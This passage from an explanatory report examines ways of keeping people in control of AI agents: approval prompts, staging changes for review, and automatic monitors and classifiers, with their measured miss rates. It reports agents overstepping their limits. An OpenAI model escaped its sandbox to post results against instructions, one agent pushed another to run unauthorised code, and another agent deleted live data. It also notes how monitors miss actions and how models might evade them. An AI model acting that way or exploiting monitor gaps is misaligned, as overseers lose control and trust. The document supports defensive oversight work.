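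Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
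| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Even with the short description, participants rejected 45% of harmful requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But the participants had nothing else to do, and half the requests were harmful. A developer who is in the middle of a project and sees one harmful request in 2,000 is more like one of Anthropic's testers. The experiment is therefore a better guide to which prompts work best than to how many errors people catch in everyday use.

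### Stating the consequence

The fourth prompt in the experiment quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the reviewer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence lowered harmful approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Participants also decided about five seconds faster than with the full log. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they still approved 7 of 30 requests with each format.

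Better prompts take longer to answer and lead to more refusals. At the rates in the table, a developer who gets 200 prompts a day would spend nearly two hours on them and refuse about 28 harmless actions. They are practical only for a small number of actions.

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that mention the risk, instead of long logs. It describes Tencent's coding agent, which explains complex shell commands in plain language. For a database backup, the explanation adds that the original data will stay unchanged. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether an action is recoverable.

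However, an explanation can be wrong if its source is wrong. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, so an approval prompt written by the agent would probably have repeated the mistake. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by building the explanation from a separate record of what the agent did. That record can also be incomplete, since their monitor missed about one in ten violations in a separate test.

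### Asking less often

Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that people would judge better if they saw fewer prompts, although the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests they would. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

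The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions that people blocked was 20 percentage points lower with them. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them.

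The two designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the weaker protection. Perhaps people who had just written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk. Eighteen prompts are also too few to cause much fatigue. Cutting 200 prompts to 16 could still help, but mainly if the removed categories get a firm "allow" or "never".

### A second approver and planted errors

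*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests having a second person review consequential actions. If two reviewers each catch half of the harmful requests independently, together they catch 75%. But they see the same prompt, so their mistakes aren't independent. Suppose that nobody could recognise 40% of harmful requests from the prompt and that each reviewer catches five sixths of the rest. Each still catches 50%, but together they catch only 58%. The second reviewer is more useful if they know something that isn't in the prompt, for example because they run the database.

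IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low refusal rate may mean that reviewers are approving requests without thinking, but a good reviewer also refuses few requests when harmful ones are rare. Response times are easier to interpret. At 238 words a minute, a 40-word request takes ten seconds to read, so somebody who approves it after two seconds hasn't read it.

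If one request in 2,000 is harmful, a company would need about 200 working days to see how a developer handles 20 harmful requests. If it planted two harmless fakes a day, it could see how the developer handles 20 fakes in ten days. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests a break, a change of task or retraining for a developer who misses a fake. The fakes might also keep reviewers more alert, though the paper doesn't test this.

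### Working around a held action

If the whole agent stops whenever it needs approval, people have a reason to answer hastily or remove the approval step. Nannini and colleagues propose that the agent pause only the work that depends on the action awaiting approval and continue with everything else.

Suppose an agent doing a company's bookkeeping asks to pay a supplier and will e-mail the supplier a confirmation after paying. It also has 50 minutes of work on travel expenses. The approver answers after 45 minutes. If the agent stopped completely while it waited, it would finish the expenses 95 minutes after asking. If it held back only the payment and the confirmation, it would finish the expenses after 50 minutes, and the approver could take time over the payment without delaying anything else.

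To do this, the software has to know which tasks depend on each other, and it could miss a dependency. For example, if the expenses report also includes the company's bank balance, it depends on the payment. Circumstances can also change during the wait. Someone might pay the supplier by hand in those 45 minutes, and the agent would then pay the same invoice again. Nannini and colleagues therefore want the software to check dependent actions against current information before running them. They haven't tested the proposal.

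## Can an agent's actions be held back until a person has reviewed them?

A person at an approval gate usually has to judge an action, such as running "python3 setup.py", before seeing what it does. With deferred commit, the agent does the work first, on a copy or in a queue, and a person reviews the results before they take effect. The agent can run at full speed because its changes to the copy don't affect the real data.

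### Working on a copy

Deferred commit has five steps:

1. The agent works on a copy of the data. Actions that can't happen on a copy, such as sending an e-mail, go into a queue.
2. When the agent reads something it has changed, it gets the changed version. Everyone else still gets the original.
3. Software compares the copy with the original and lists the differences and the queued actions.
4. A person reviews the list, often after automatic tests have checked it.
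5. The person commits the changes, which makes them real, or discards them.

Without the second step, an agent that had renamed a file couldn't find it under its new name. *ShellVis* (2026), which describes a tool for trying out shell scripts safely, explains how a union file system does this without copying a whole disk. The script reads the original version of each file until it changes that file. The file system then saves the changed version in a separate "delta" directory and uses it for later reads. BranchFS, a similar system for agents described in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), also leaves a marker in place of each deleted file so that the original doesn't reappear.

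In the alleged loss of 48,218 live files, running the script on a copy first would have given a reviewer a list of 55,550 proposed deletions instead of a 103-second deadline. The old test copy contained only 7,332 files, so the reviewer would have seen from the total alone that something was wrong. But the review copy has to cover every path the script can reach. *ShellVis* reports that a script can escape some of these copies by using a file's full path, and the Windows junctions might have let this script escape in a similar way.

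### Pull requests and infrastructure plans

Programmers have long worked this way. They make changes on a branch, a separate version of the code, and open a pull request that shows reviewers how it differs from the main version. Merging the branch adds the changes to the main version.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that agents can weaken this arrangement. The person who approved a merge used to hold the login that carried it out, but now the agent may hold it and could merge without approval. In their design, only a separate program has the login, and it checks that the approval covers the exact version it is about to merge. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor can typically use the user's logins when they run commands, so a review page by itself doesn't enforce the review.

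Engineers who manage cloud servers often review a plan before applying it. A tool such as Terraform compares the setup they want with what exists and lists what it would create, change or destroy. If a plan to change a password includes destroying a storage volume, the reviewer can see that before it happens. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, proposes adding to the plan the results of completed checks, steps for trying the change on a small part of the network first, and the conditions for reversing it.

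Some databases have branches too. In *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database for agents, one command creates a branch and another merges it. Dropping the branch leaves the original data unchanged. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often. These figures don't show whether anyone reviewed the results.

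### Transactions, logs and sagas

A transaction is a change that happens completely or not at all, and using one could have protected the earlier price conversion. If a bank uses a transaction to move £100 between two accounts, the money can't leave the first without arriving in the second. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as a transaction. The task's effects become final only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the software reverses them or compensates for them.

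A write-ahead log protects a transaction against crashes, because the database records what it is about to do before doing it. If the bank's computer fails after taking the £100, it finds the entry when it restarts and either completes the transfer or puts the money back.

Two-phase commit extends a transaction across several systems. To book a flight and a hotel together, a coordinator first asks both companies to hold a place and promise that they can confirm it. It waits until both agree before telling them to confirm. Few of the outside services that agents use support two-phase commit.

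A saga commits each step immediately but pairs it with a compensating step. If the hotel booking succeeds and the flight booking fails, the saga cancels the hotel booking. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the idea in 1987, and *SagaLLM* (2025) applies it to agents. The system saves each step's inputs and outputs, so it can compensate for a step even if the agent that took it is no longer available. Compensation doesn't restore everything, though. The hotel may charge a fee, and it may already have turned away another guest.

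### A batch with 300 records, 12 refunds and 12 e-mails

Suppose a gym asks an agent to move 300 members to a cheaper plan. Twelve have already paid the old price, so each should get a £20 refund and an e-mail about it.

The agent changes the 300 records on a branch of the database. It then searches for members who have paid more than their tariff requires. Because it reads from the branch, it finds the 12 who have overpaid under the new tariff. It requests the refunds and writes the e-mails, and the software queues them all. The agent gets a reply that they are waiting, so it doesn't assume that anyone has received the money.

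The software then lists the differences. In 297 records only the tariff has changed, but in three the agent has also changed the payment date. Eleven refunds are for £20 and one is for £2,000, because the agent entered the amount in pence. An automatic test confirms that every refund goes to one of the 300 members and that nobody gets two. The reviewer reads the three unusual records, the refunds and the e-mails, 27 items in all. At 20 seconds each, this takes nine minutes, whereas reading all 324 would take 108. The reviewer corrects the payment dates and the £2,000 refund, then commits the batch.

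| Part of the batch | Before the commit | Order of commit | If someone finds an error later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 record changes | On a branch | First, in one transaction | Restore the old values |
| 12 refunds | In a queue | Second | Ask for the money back |
| 12 e-mails | In a queue | Last, each after its refund | Send a correction |

The software updates the records first because, if that step fails, the transaction leaves all 300 as they were and no money has moved. If one of the refunds then fails because a card has expired, the software holds back that member's e-mail and sends the other eleven. If the e-mails had gone first, the gym would have told that member about a refund that never arrived. The software also logs each refund under a unique number, so the payment service can reject duplicates if the software crashes and tries again.

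Many tools available to agents take actions that, like the e-mails, cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on 20 servers. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they classed 115 (57%) as irreversible. The ratings are drafts. When one of the two researchers later rated 148 of the tools again with AI help, he moved 67 to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one. Software can still hold many irreversible actions in a queue, but the review has to happen before they are carried out.

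### Agent systems that hold back changes

An early proposal, *GoEX* (2024), mostly acted first and asked people to review the outcome. A language model generated each action along with a second action meant to reverse it. For databases, the user could instead keep a transaction open until they committed or cancelled it. This guaranteed that they could undo the change but might make other people wait to use the database. A generated reversal avoided the wait but might be wrong, so GoEX could test it on a small mock database. For outside services, its stated philosophy was to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once" and to record whether the reversal had worked, but even one error is too many if it deletes a company's database.

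Later systems hold back more actions. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether software can delay or reverse them. In its holiday-booking example, the agent reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately because it can cancel them. The system holds the confirmation e-mail until every reservation has succeeded.

They tested this with 500 e-mails that should not have gone out, for instance because an earlier step had failed:

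| Method | Wrong e-mails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Return to a saved checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with e-mail wrongly classified | 300 |

Two other methods also sent none, so Atomix isn't the only way to hold back an e-mail. The last row shows how much the result depends on whoever classifies the tools. In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail during customer-service tasks. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind, and the checkpoint method completed 16. Six other methods each completed at most two.

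*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks how the steps of a task fit together. It keeps file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in a queue, and it records which earlier results each action used. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the record shows that the message derives from the log with the key.

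On 45 risky tasks, an unprotected agent broke the rules every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of these violations before they happened, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it would probably do worse on other kinds. On two sets of ordinary tasks, Cordon did about as well as the unprotected agent. When a preset policy approved every request, the risky tasks took 31.4 seconds on average instead of 25.6, or 23% longer. The test used this policy in place of human reviewers, so it didn't measure how well people decide.

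*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, which stages every file change an agent makes, anywhere on the computer. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user sees the combined changes, and only the user can commit them.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a program for checking code deleted some of it. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the damage in the other three, but YoloFS still held the changes for review, so a user could reject them. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

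*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also reports that YoloFS added little work for users. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, because changes inside the project no longer needed permission.

CAPER, the system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace, reports what happened, and then keeps or discards the result. Someone asked to approve "python3 setup.py" would see which files the script had changed.

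Such systems are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some way to reverse changes in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

### Actions whose result the agent needs

In the gym example, the agent could write the e-mails before the refunds went through. If members with expired cards were to get vouchers instead, the agent would first need to know which refunds had failed. The gym could commit the refunds, give the agent the results and review the vouchers as a second batch. If the reviewer checked the queue every 30 minutes, each additional batch would wait 15 minutes on average.

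Atomix avoids some of this waiting by making reservations immediately, so the agent gets real confirmations. But the hotel learns of the booking before anyone has reviewed it, and cancelling may cost money.

### Services without a test mode

A dry run, such as an infrastructure plan, shows what an action would do without doing it. Many outside services don't offer dry runs, so the reviewer sees only the request. If the deletion at PocketOS had been queued for review, the reviewer would have seen the volume's identifier, 3d2c42fb, but nothing about the customers who depended on it.

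Developers can replace the service with an imitation, but the test then depends on how accurate the imitation is. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents using made-up replies from any tool that would change something. These tests caught failed tool calls, but they couldn't show what the real systems would have done. CAPER blocks outgoing network connections, because discarding its copy can't reverse anything that has happened elsewhere. Even a harmless command would therefore fail if it had to download a component.

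### Changes made during the review

While the batch waits, other people keep working with the original data. *AstronOS* (2026) describes a system for running long agent tasks that lets a change take effect only if the version it was checked against is still current. This prevents an old change from overwriting a newer one, but long reviews make conflicts more likely.

Suppose each of the 300 records has a 0.1% chance per hour that somebody else changes it. After one hour, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%. If the batch waits 16 hours overnight, the chance is 99%, so rejecting the whole batch over a single conflict would be impractical. On average, about five records would conflict. If the records don't depend on each other, the software could commit the other 295 and return those five to the agent.

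Comparing versions also misses some conflicts. A gym employee might refund one of the 12 members by phone while the batch is waiting. That refund wouldn't change the member's record, so the queued refund would pass the version check and the member would be paid twice. *AgileLog* (2026), on data streams that agents can write to, addresses this by checking the agent's entries together with those that others have added in the meantime.

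Undoing changes after the commit creates the same difficulty. Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways to reverse an agent's edit to a file after a second person had changed the file. Restoring the saved copy also erased the second person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in different paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision.

### Information already disclosed

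Discarding a copy doesn't take back information that has already been read. An agent can disclose a customer's name in a web search while all its e-mails are still waiting for review. YoloFS therefore prompts the user for permission before an agent reads sensitive files, such as the user's login keys.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval before any message or web request once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs in which attackers had successfully manipulated an agent. It would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 cases they could analyse, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval only before changes. The stricter rule covered the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the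 other rule. Nobody reviewed the harmful actions, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have refused them.

### Differences too large to review

In one test, researchers used YoloFS while changing and rebuilding Linux. The final commit covered more than 100,000 files and took 3.5 seconds, but a person who spent ten seconds on each file would need about 278 hours to review them. Most of these files would normally come from the compiler, so a reviewer could concentrate on the edited source code, but this is reasonable only if the compiler produced all the other files.

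Reviewing a random sample is more likely to find widespread errors than rare ones. If an agent has copied the wrong price into all 300 customer records, any sample will contain the mistake, though the reviewer has to know the right price to notice it. If only three records are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 27% chance of including at least one of them.

Another way to reduce the work is to reuse earlier decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a design that allows this only when the relevant details match once their formatting is standardised, and the same approval policy applies. They tested it on 271,035 records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions, but not in a working company. The number of reviews it saved varied by type of work.

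### Whether reviewers would notice the errors

When an action can wait, deferred commit lets a person review it without a deadline instead of intervening live. The reviewer still has to recognise the error, as at an approval gate. That should be easier when they see the finished changes rather than a tool call, particularly if the software points out unusual changes. The evaluations of Atomix, Cordon and YoloFS didn't measure how well people review staged changes, so they don't show how much easier it is.

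Results from reviews of finished work suggest that reviewers would still miss many problems. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could see the code but missed most of the silent defects. In one of the three YoloFS tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage, a script had copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. Claude Code noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of the job. A user who relied on its account might approve the deletion too.

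Reviewers may also approve a batch without reading it, as many people do with single requests. The software can then send all 12 refunds within seconds, which again leaves no time to intervene. The gym could limit the damage by paying one refund and checking that the right amount arrived before releasing the other 11. This would catch an error that affected every refund, but would probably miss the single refund for £2,000.

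## Can automatic monitors halt an agent and leave the judgement to a person?

If the gym's reviewer approves the batch without reading it, nobody will notice the £2,000 refund. Software can check each refund as it goes out, at any hour, and pause the agent when something looks wrong. A person then decides whether the agent may continue. Only the software has to be fast, because a paused agent does no harm while it waits, provided the pause also stops its background jobs. Similarly, in nuclear plants, automatic systems provide protection in the first minutes and the crew makes decisions later.

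In the invented deletion run, suppose a monitor has a 90% chance of holding the delete command before it runs, and the person who reviews it has the usual 60% chance of recognising the problem. The chance of preventing the loss is then 54%, compared with 1.5% for the half-attentive watcher. An approval gate would do slightly better, at 60%, but with a monitor the person reads only the actions it holds.

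### Fixed rules and classifiers

A fixed rule compares an action with a preset limit. If a company caps an agent's spending at $500 a day, the payment service refuses any payment that would exceed the cap, and anyone can test this in advance. But the cap would still allow a $400 payment to the wrong supplier.

A classifier is a model that classifies actions as acceptable or unacceptable. It is often a language model that is given both the action and the user's request. It could block the $400 payment because the user had named a different supplier. It could also get this wrong, and nobody can list all its errors in advance.

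### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic check that has been replacing permission prompts, uses both. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit them inside the project without further checks. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier before it runs. The classifier's first stage gives only a yes-or-no result and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about it at greater length. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few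 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the output of those tools or the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

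Auto mode should block an agent that responds to a login error by searching configuration files for other credentials, which is nearly what the PocketOS agent did. If the agent used the built-in tools for reading files, the classifier would not check the search. But a delete request sent as a shell command would still have to pass the classifier before the nine-second deletion began.

Auto mode only partly leaves the judgement to a person. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, but if the agent is running without a screen, it ends the run instead. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user consents. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command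 themselves.

### Tests of the classifier

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). They gave Claude Code 128 server-management requests with a clear goal but an unclear target, scope or risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. More than a third of these were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier.

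The first three rows of the table come from Anthropic's tests and the last two from this evaluation.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases of overstepping, and ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Invented data leaks | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous requests, 160 actions the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
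| Ambiguous requests, all 253 actions | 81.0% | Not reported |

Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict each other, because they chose requests that were hard to interpret. They also tested the April 2026 version of the classifier. Anthropic has since given it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

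More information of that kind doesn't help when the harm is inside a program that the command starts, as it could be with "python3 setup.py". *Shall We Approve?* tested 102 tasks with damage hidden this way, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks when auto mode checked the commands with an OpenAI model as its classifier, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked them.

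CAPER first runs each command in an isolated copy of the environment, then gives a separate model a short list of the effects and lets it decide whether to block the command. Harm still occurred in 7.8% of cases, and the model blocked 1% of the matching harmless cases. Without the list, the same model blocked 61.8% of those harmless cases, so a stricter classifier is a poor substitute for better evidence. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, so checking every call would slow an agent that makes 2.5 calls a minute by about 13%.

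### OpenAI's monitoring of action sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that the company built after trouble with an internal model designed to work for long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only to the chat service Slack, but it followed a public benchmark's instructions to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results.

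OpenAI concluded that a sequence of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, even if each step looks acceptable. It paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the session and resumes the work if the alarm was false.

The published evidence for this monitor is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no miss or false-alarm rates. One of the misses it rated low-severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran.

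OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger system for training and test runs. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

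Pausing when in doubt is the right default, but in this system a person has to pause the agent, which might continue for an hour first. That would be a great improvement on an attack lasting three days, but still slow compared with the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that when one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code during the attack, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI now calls for safeguards that work at the agents' speed.

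### SafetyDrift and 3.7 steps of warning

A monitor that warned people early enough might not need to pause the agent. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports a monitor that flagged 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

The study used 40 simulated tasks in four groups: data handling, research and communication, system administration, and debugging. Claude Sonnet carried these out in 357 runs of about eight steps each. In a typical case, a user asks the agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reads customer records, saves them to a file and sends an e-mail that includes the raw data.

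The monitor keeps track of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It combines these into a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. From past runs, the researchers estimated how likely an agent is to move from one level to another at each step. At "mild", it has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at "mild" and a 13% chance of moving to "elevated", where the chance of a violation is 7% a step. Its chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

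0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

or about 24%. Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor uses separate estimates for each group of tasks and raises an alarm when the chance passes a threshold.

In 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation and 4 of the 34 that didn't. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 and wrongly flagged 13.

Dhodapkar and Pishori measure the warning only in steps. If each step took 24 seconds, the average in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, a person would have 89 seconds to respond. In the bursts between long waits, when a new step begins about every five seconds, the person would have less than 19. The watcher in the earlier example needs 25 seconds, so the warning would be long enough at the average pace but too short during a burst. Both times are well short of the nearly four minutes that people in the trace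 experiment took to judge a run. If the monitor paused the agent when it raised the alarm, though, the person would have no deadline, and it wouldn't matter whether the warning came one step ahead or four.

The 94.7% is also less impressive than it looks, because knowing the type of task was about as useful as watching the agent. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical ones did. Flagging every communication and data-handling run before it started would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 171 runs (12%).

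Violations are so common partly because a run counts as one if the agent reads sensitive data and then sends an e-mail, even if it removed everything sensitive first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this definition may inflate the numbers. A company that used the monitor on communication tasks like these could expect a pause in nearly every run.

### One real alarm in 112

Harmful actions are much rarer in ordinary work than in these tests. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. The monitor has a 90% chance of catching it and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

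false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 a day

real alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 a day

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / 100.9 = 0.9%

Only one alarm in 112 is real. If each took as long to judge as a run in the trace experiment, one person would spend six and a half hours a day judging them. Because so few are real, alarms can cause the same fatigue as approval requests.

| Monitor | Alarms a day | Share that are real |
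|---|---|---|
| The example | 101 | 0.9% |
| Claude Code's first stage alone | 851 | 0.1% |
| Claude Code's two stages | 41 | 2% |
| The example, irreversible actions only | Fewer than 2 | 53% |

The table shows why Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms. Claude Code also saves people most of the remaining work, because the agent usually tries again after a false alarm.

The last row assumes that 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' tool calls, and that the harmful one is among those 80. Checking only these actions makes the alarms worth reading. But the 1% false-alarm rate is probably too low for them, because harmless deletions look more like harmful ones than ordinary actions do. At the 31.9% rate that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous requests, the monitor would raise 25 false alarms a day.

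### Whether only machines can oversee machines

SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) argues that only AI can keep up with AI. Its author, Emre Kazim, co-founded the AI governance company Holistic AI, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He wants people to set the rules, decide when an agent must stop and take responsibility for the results, while software monitors the agents. Critics compare this to letting the police govern themselves. Kazim replies that the comparison fails if a separate system does the monitoring, people set that system's limits, and its actions are logged, open to inspection and reversible.

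The best evidence for his position is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and it did equally well late in a session. Testers rejected six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding one of these testers as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

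Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence, because users may choose the two modes for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

But the argument shows only that people can't check actions at the agent's speed. A delay, an approval gate or a deferred commit gives them time to check an action before it takes effect. Anthropic itself still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

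The opposing position is that a monitor moves the problem to software that nobody checks. People can see its false alarms but not its misses. If one harmful action occurs each day and a monitor catches 90% of them, one gets through every ten days on average, and on that day the alarm screen looks the same as on a day with no harmful action. Gaps in coverage are just as hard to see. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run that used tools. Capable models may also learn to evade the monitors.

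Passing an observation to people isn't enough either. An OpenAI team saw agents using their message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that activity was. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, about seven weeks after the team first saw the activity.

This objection is a good reason to check the monitor, which people can do at their own pace. Planted fakes, like those proposed for human reviewers, would show how much it misses. Apollo's second round of attacks tested Claude Code's classifier in a similar way, since Anthropic never had access to those attacks. After it was improved, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. Such tests can measure only the failures testers think of.

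The monitor can also stop working, in which case the agent shouldn't carry on unchecked. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a sensible default for one such case, where the session starts with manual approval if a user selects auto mode and it isn't available.
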